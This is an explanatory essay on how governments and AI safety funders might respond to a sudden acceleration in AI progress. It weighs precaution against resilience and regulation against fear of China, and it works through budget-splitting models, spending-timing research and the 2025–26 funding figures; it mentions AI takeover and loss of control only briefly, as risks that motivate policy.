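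He argues for a law on the grounds that one unsafe company can put the public at risk even if most behave safely. Anthropic already follows some of the principles voluntarily, so a law would probably cost its rivals more. That is a reason to examine the details closely, though a company's interest in a rule doesn't show that the rule is bad.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals have met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks Republicans may be willing to cooperate on safety after seeing the consequences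 of inaction.

### Precaution or resilience?

Amodei's speed limits are precautionary, meaning they would restrict AI before anyone has proved that it causes the harm they are meant to prevent. The main alternative is resilience, which means making society better at absorbing harm and recovering from it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, but over decades, because organisations take a long time to adopt new methods. That leaves time to notice problems and adjust. They prefer measures that help however AI develops, such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection and stronger defences against cyberattacks. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few companies, because such restrictions concentrate power, keep good tools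 from defenders, and fail completely once a single model leaks.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that within 2–10 years AI will enter a loop of self-improvement and become able to do things that the normal-technology view considers impossible. If so, hospitals' slow adoption of AI is irrelevant, because the danger could arise inside one company. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) also criticizes the normal-technology view, but on the grounds that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. That weakens the comparison with earlier technologies, but it is also a reason to distrust a confident forecast of rapid self-improvement.

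Since then, METR has found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, as the AI Futures Project expected. But AI's effects on GDP and employment have been small, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted.

The choice between restrictions and resilience depends more on how much of the expected harm society could recover from than on the exact pace of progress. Suppose that for the same money, restrictions would halve every kind of harm, while resilience would remove 60% of the recoverable harm and none of the rest. Resilience is then the better investment only if unrecoverable harm makes up less than a sixth of the expected total. Someone who mainly fears fraud and cyberattacks should prefer resilience, but someone who sees even a small chance of a permanent loss of control probably should not rely on it alone.

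Faster progress than expected can raise that share, because it leaves less time to catch a problem while it can still be corrected. Resilience is no less useful in itself, and better defences also reduce the damage while the government argues about restrictions.

In the RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply similar reasoning to rivalry between states. They worry that governments will race recklessly if they think the first to build AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, so that a rival has less to gain from getting ahead or attacking. The strategy, which aims neither to win the race nor to slow it, is based on developments that stabilised the Cold War's nuclear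 rivalry.

Rideout appeals to a surprised government because the government can adopt it without knowing how fast AI will progress. But hardening data centres and military systems takes years, so the strategy could still come too late if progress speeds up. It also mainly addresses conflict between states, so it offers a regulator little help if the danger comes from an American company's own model.

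Governments have begun some resilience work. The June order directed federal agencies to prioritise the cyber defence of national security, military and civilian government systems, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Hospitals, water companies and local governments also need protection, and many of them can't pay for it themselves.

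### The fear of falling behind China

This fear has already shaped American policy. Less than two weeks before the June order, Trump postponed a signing ceremony for a similar policy because he worried it could weaken America's technological lead, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026).

The objection is much stronger against some tools than others. Incident reports barely reduce the American lead, and neither does a month of testing before public release, provided that the company can use the model for its own research in the meantime. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day waiting period for research use would delay superintelligence by 126 days. That is about a third to two-thirds of a 6–12 month lead, if Chinese laboratories neither slow down nor depend on American models. A permanent cap on capabilities could eliminate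 the lead.

To protect the lead by other means, Amodei wants the United States to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China, block Chinese companies' remote access to data centres, secure model weights and prevent rivals from copying models by training on their outputs. If these measures widened the lead by four months, they would make up for the 60-day wait. But they could make an agreement with China harder to reach, although the two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

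Regulators should also check whether a restriction meant for rivals hurts their own side. The June letter covered foreign employees at Anthropic, so a control intended to keep models from adversaries could also have denied access to some of the people improving the models' safeguards.

### If the surprise proves temporary

If a government reacted to the acceleration of 2026 and AI progress then returned to its old rate, some of its measures would become less burdensome without being changed. Under a 60-day wait for each new frontier model, a company that trains four such models a year would wait about 240 days in total, while a company that trains one would wait 60. Mandatory testing and incident reporting would also require less work if there were fewer models and incidents. A limit on the pace of progress would do little harm, as long as the government did not set it below the ordinary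 rate.

A fixed computation threshold that is hard to change will be wrong whether progress is fast or slow. As chips get cheaper, more companies will use over 10^25 or 10^26 operations to train models that are no longer remarkable, so a rule meant for a handful of laboratories would gradually cover universities and small firms. Better training methods can also let a dangerous model stay below the threshold.

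| Measure | What remains if progress slows |
|---|---|
| Incident reports and evaluator access | Useful evidence at a falling cost |
| Spending on cyber and other defences | Protection against human attackers |
| Adjustable thresholds | Little unnecessary burden, if officials raise them |
| Restrictions with an expiry date | At most a limited period of unnecessary cost, unless legislators renew them out of habit |
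| Unpublished emergency orders | Uncertainty about when the government will act again |
| Permanent bans or licences for all large models | A lasting burden and an agency with a reason to keep it |

Germany's nuclear phase-out shows how much harm the last kind of response can do. But a government that uses only the measures at the top of the table is relying on them to be enough if fast progress continues. Reports and evaluators can reveal that a model is dangerous without giving anyone the power to stop it. While it is unclear whether fast progress will continue, the best thing a government can do is pass a law that gives a named agency that power, with a published standard of evidence, a deadline for its decisions and a right of appeal. If progress slows, the agency may never need to use it.

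## How should funders move their money after a surprise?

A funder that comes to expect faster AI progress should move money towards work that will be useful soon, though often less than half of its budget. The right amount depends on how quickly extra spending loses its value, how much good a grant does in each possible future, and how long each project takes. Private funders of AI safety expect to give more than three times as much in 2026 as in 2025, so many can add urgent work without ending long projects.

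### Splitting a budget between two futures

Suppose a funder has some projects that help only if advanced AI arrives in about three years, and others that help only if it takes more than ten. Both futures matter equally. If *p* is the probability of the fast future and *f* is its share of the budget, the funder should choose *f* to maximise

*p* × *u*(*f*) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(1 − *f*)

where *u* is the good that an amount of spending does. If every dollar did the same good, the funder should put everything on the likelier future. But a funder pays for its best projects first, so each further dollar usually does less. At the best split, the last dollar does as much expected good in either future.

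With logarithmic returns, each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good, and the last dollar's value is proportional to 1/*f* in the fast future and 1/(1 − *f*) in the slow one. The best split therefore satisfies

*p*/*f* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)

which gives *f* = *p*. If the probability of fast progress rises from 20% to 35%, the fast future's share of the budget also rises from 20% to 35%.

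With square-root returns, four times the money does twice the good. The last dollar's value is now proportional to 1/√*f*, and the same reasoning gives

*f*/(1 − *f*) = (*p*/(1 − *p*))²

The funder squares the odds to decide how to split the money. If the fast future has a 20% probability, the odds are 1 to 4, so the funder should split the money 1 to 16, which gives the fast future about 6%. At 35%, the odds are 7 to 13, the split is 49 to 169, and the fast future gets about 22%.

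Square-root returns diminish more slowly, so a funder who assumes them puts more money into the likelier future. But the fast future's share rises by 15 to 17 percentage points in both cases. Two funders who disagree about returns would therefore start with very different splits and still move about the same share of their budgets.

With either kind of returns, keeping the old split after the surprise would do as much good as losing about 6% of the budget and splitting the rest optimally. Reallocating is therefore not worth it if cancelled contracts and lost staff would waste more than that.

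A funder may be right to spend most of its money on the less likely future, because a grant may do more good there. If the same spending does *a* times as much good in the fast future as in the other one, the funder should multiply the odds of the fast future by *a* before splitting the budget. If the fast future has a 35% probability, it should get more than half the budget once *a* exceeds 65/35, or about 1.9.

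Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, questions the common assumption that *a* is well above 1 for funders. People often assume this because few are preparing for very early dates and the danger is greater if AI arrives then. The note compares futures in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It estimates that, if AI does not take over, the future would be worth 30–50% more with a 2035 date than with a 2027 date, mainly because a slower transition makes it harder for a few people to seize power.

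An experienced researcher who can start today might reduce the risk enough in the 2027 case to outweigh that difference. A funder probably can't, because new organisations need time to hire people and use the money well. If a funder counts the slow future as 1.4 times as important as the fast one, the surprise raises the fast future's share of the budget from 15% to 28% with logarithmic returns, and from 3% to 13% with square-root returns.

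The split should also apply to the whole field's spending, not to each funder's. If other funders already spend 60% of the field's money on preparing for fast AI progress and the right figure is 35%, a small funder should spend all of its money on preparing for slow progress, even if it has just become more worried about fast progress.

### Projects that finish too late

A project loses its value in the fast future if it finishes after AI arrives. Suppose a four-year project would be worth *V* if completed in time, and *p* is the probability that AI arrives in three years. The project's expected value is (1 − *p*) × *V*, which falls from 0.8*V* to 0.65*V* when *p* rises from 20% to 35%.

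A one-year project that costs the same and helps in both futures keeps its full value. The long project is the better choice only if it is worth more than 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as much before the surprise, or 1/0.65 = 1.54 times as much after it. The surprise should change the funder's decision only about long projects worth between 1.25 and 1.54 times as much as the one-year project.

Funders should treat a long project that is nearly finished as a short one. With a year to go, the four-year project would finish in time in both futures, and the funder would pay only the remaining quarter of the cost to get all of the value. A funder that needs to cut long projects should start with those that have not begun.

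### When to spend

A funder also has to choose how much to spend each year and how much to save. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled a single funder who controls all the money for AI safety. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. In simplified form, money *M* and research *R* change at the rates

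d*M*/d*t* = *rM* − *x* − *y*

d*R*/d*t* = *x*^0.3 − 0.03*R*

where *r* is the rate of return, *x* is spending on research and *y* is spending on influence. The exponent of 0.3 means that doubling research spending produces only 1.23 times as much research. The last term means that research becomes about 3% less useful each year. Influence has steeper diminishing returns, with an exponent of 0.2, and half of it fades in less than three years.

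Research and influence together determine how likely AGI is to go well if it arrives in a given year. The relationship is S-shaped, so the first money spent helps little, the next helps a lot, and any after that helps little again. The model searches for the spending schedule that gives the highest average chance of success across the possible arrival dates.

The main inputs were $4 billion of capital, growing by 20% a year at first and later by 8.5%, and a 2% yearly discount for other catastrophes. These are the best average spending rates for 2022–2030, as a share of capital:

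| Median date of AGI | Safety is easy | Safety is of medium difficulty | Safety is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 6–8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–9% |

Funders were spending 3% at most. The hard case is the most sensitive to when AGI arrives because of the S-shaped curve. If AGI is far off, the funder can save until it has enough money to reach the steep part of the curve, but if AGI is close, there is no time to save.

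Higher returns could justify saving more, because savings grow faster, or spending more, because the funder is richer. In this model, the best spending rate falls when returns fall, but it stays above what funders were spending.

The model is less precise than the table makes it look. It has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook says some of the estimates came from five minutes' thought. When Cook let nearly all the inputs vary, the best constant spending rate was only 4–6% a year, and the best plan with a single change was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. Even the ideal schedule was usually only 5–15% better than spending each year's returns and leaving the capital alone.

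The model's starting capital also shows how risky saving can be. It was based on about $32 billion of donors' wealth, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt less than three weeks after the model appeared.

The model predates the recent acceleration and fits it poorly. Even its shortest timeline, with a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, is slower than the AI Futures Project's current forecast. It also assumes that AI progress does not speed up safety research, except perhaps in a short final period. Finally, it leaves out research that other people fund, which Cook and Corlouer consider the biggest weakness of their work.

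A newer model also supports early spending, but of a laboratory's computing power rather than a donor's money. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, simulates a laboratory that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In the simulation, moving computing power from customers to safety, mostly early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is smaller to begin with. Committing the computing power before anyone knows which safety methods will work has little downside, unless the safety work also makes AI more capable. The exact figures depend on the assumed link between safety research and risk, so donors should treat them with caution.

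### Should donors wait for better AI?

Some philanthropists argue for saving most of their money because AI may soon advance very fast. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Tom Davidson discuss the case for spending it during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves AI. By then, investments in AI might have grown 10- to 100-fold, and a foundation could pay for AI systems to do research without having to find and train people. MacAskill worries that good philanthropy may depend on learning from real projects, which more AI labour can't speed up.

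*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a reply published by the charitable grants platform Manifund, proposes that a large donor give away 30–50% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. It reports that a draft by MacAskill suggested about 5%. Many future donors already hold shares in AI companies, so their wealth will grow as fast as the money a donor saves. A donor who gives $1 billion now might provide half of the year's funding. If the donor let the money grow tenfold first, the $10 billion might be only 1% of annual funding of $1 trillion.

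This comparison assumes that a donor's impact is proportional to their share of all funding, which makes giving now 50 times as good as waiting. If impact instead grows with the square root of total funding, giving now is only about 2.6 times as good, because the first gift raises the total from $1 billion to $2 billion and the later one raises it from $990 billion to $1,000 billion. Waiting could still be better if AI workers made each dollar more than 2.6 times as effective. But the donor would need to be confident that people will still control events by then, and that the money will arrive in time to matter.

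A fall in AI shares would do the most harm to projects designed for a future with slow AI progress. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely it is that the leading laboratories will lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent reported an AI model's estimate of 10% and would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that several major donors have much of their wealth tied to AI, so they could be richest if progress is fast and poorest if it stalls. Such donors can sell some shares now and set the money aside to protect long projects.

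### What funders changed in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest private funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organization committed $168 million to AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

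The table uses Coefficient's figures for its own giving and rough figures from *AI safety funder bulletin* for other funders.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff working on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351m | Over $1bn | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | 2 |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m | 8 |
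| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | 2 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20m | 2 |
| Manifund | $6m | $6m | 1 |

The total rises from about $0.5 billion to $1.8 billion. Some of the money is counted twice because funders give through one another, and the 2026 figures are partly plans or extrapolations. Longview's 2026 figure, for example, is twice what it gave in the first half of the year.

Coefficient cites shorter AI timelines as one reason for increasing its giving, but it also expects a wave of new donors and wants organisations to be ready for their money. It has also increased its giving in fields that have little to do with AI. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) announces faster spending, including $1 billion for programmes recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell.

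Coefficient's budget still shifted towards AI safety. The bulletin puts its total giving at about $1 billion in 2025, and *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that it was on track for $2 billion in 2026. AI safety's share therefore rose from about 35% to 50%. If the share had stayed the same, the AI safety budget would have doubled to about $700 million, so roughly $300 million of the increase came from a change in priorities.

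Coefficient also sped up its decisions. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient approved $10 million for a mathematician's new AI safety institute 12 days after the first conversation. It also made larger grants, including $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation doing alignment research. Another funder, the Astralis Foundation, offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. Its *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* says the application should take less than an hour and promises a final decision within eight weeks.

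Coefficient set up a team to plan for advanced AI arriving within a few years, while its other AI teams plan for a range of dates. It thinks most of its work would be worth doing even if advanced AI took much longer.

Some of the new money supports adaptation to AI instead of safety research. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a $10–30 million Coefficient programme on how advanced AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. The OpenAI Foundation gave $50 million to 163 American nonprofits that provide community services, arts and local journalism (*Supporting Communities*, 2026).

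Private funders made all these changes, so the changes do not show whether government research agencies also moved money. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that governments' AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff. A government with this problem could raise its research budget and still lack the people to choose good projects.

### Should funders keep paying for long projects?

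Some work is useful only if it starts early. Forethought's examples include outreach to students, support for junior politicians who may later hold higher office, and building up AI safety research in China. If funders stop such work for three years because they expect AI to arrive, and it does not, they can't make up for the lost time by spending more later.

New organisations also take time to become good at their work, so early grants create opportunities for later donors. Berger gave Smith a rough figure of $40 billion a year in new giving, for all causes, if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public. Anthropic has since done so. If 5% of that went to AI safety, it would exceed everything in the table. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that current donors should therefore focus on starting projects, because large funders are reasonably good at making the second and third grants.

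But the projects may finish too late. Suppose training a safety researcher takes two years, and AI makes human researchers unnecessary after three years in the fast future and 12 in the slow one. The training then produces one year of work in the fast future and ten in the slow one. If the fast future has a 20% chance, the average is 8.2 years of work. If it has a 35% chance, the average falls to 6.85.

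If the same money could instead hire seven experienced researchers for a year, the funder should prefer training before the surprise and hiring after it. But hiring is only barely better after the surprise, and seven good researchers may not be available. If the funder can get them only by outbidding another safety organisation, hiring adds little to the field as a whole, while training brings in new people.

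Basic research is harder to defend this way, because it may produce nothing useful until the end. It can still be worth funding if AI can finish the work faster, or if the early results would help people supervise AI researchers. A funder could ask applicants what useful results they would have if the project stopped after one year. Applicants proposing a training programme or a new institute can usually give a good answer, but those proposing a ten-year theoretical programme often can't. Such theoretical programmes belong in the share of the budget for the slow future, which is still 65% or more in the worked example.

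### Why money can't move faster

Funders are short of people who can find and judge projects. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from Coefficient, estimates that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Without that hire, the money would usually sit unspent for another year. As its AI timelines shortened, Coefficient closed an open call for proposals so that its staff could recruit founders for projects nobody had proposed, though recruiting founders takes far more staff time per dollar granted.

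A commenter on the post doubted that the shortage of grantmakers was so severe and named five established organisations that could each probably use another $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away millions with temporary staff who investigate for a month or two. Coefficient replied that some organisations want other donors, some would use extra money well but not well enough to meet its standard, and others are waiting for staff to review them. More grantmakers would help only the organisations waiting for review. The rest of the money is unspent because of the standard the funder has chosen, which it should reconsider if it thinks time is short.

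Lower standards have drawbacks too. Suppose careful reviews let a funder support 20 projects a year that each do 3 units of good, while quick reviews let it support 40 that each do 2. Quick reviews do more good, 80 units to 60, but if just one of the 40 projects did 20 units of harm instead, their total would fall to 58. Another commenter thinks Coefficient's old grant to OpenAI looks terrible in hindsight. Quick reviews therefore suit small grants that could at worst waste money. A grant that might speed up dangerous AI research or discredit the field should get a slower review, even when time is short.

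Too much money can also damage a field. MacAskill and Davidson note that overspending may attract people who mainly want the money. The OpenAI Foundation's expected giving is $125 million per AI safety staff member, compared with about $14 million at Coefficient. A foundation with so few staff for its budget can make a few very large grants or rely on outside advisers, but it will have little capacity to check how recipients use the money.

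Earlier promises limit how much a funder can move. Suppose it has $100 million a year, spends $20 million on the fast future and wants to spend $35 million. If it has already promised $70 million to long projects, it can move only $10 million. It could break its promises, but then other recipients would hesitate to rely on its grants when hiring staff or signing leases.

Growth makes this much easier. If a funder's budget grew from $351 million to $1 billion, as Coefficient's AI safety budget is doing, the funder could raise the fast future's share from 20% to 35% and still increase spending on the slow future from $281 million to $650 million. If another funder's budget fell from $35 million to $30 million, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's may, the same change in shares would cut its slow-future spending by 30%.

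A funder with a shrinking budget can prepare for the next surprise by staggering its grants so that about a third come up for renewal each year. Each year it could then move some money without breaking a promise, and recipients would still have up to three years of security. Coefficient's recent grants are similar in length, with more than $70 million going to Redwood Research over two years and $68 million to Epoch AI over three. Both grants will end while forecasters are still finding out whether the current acceleration lasted.
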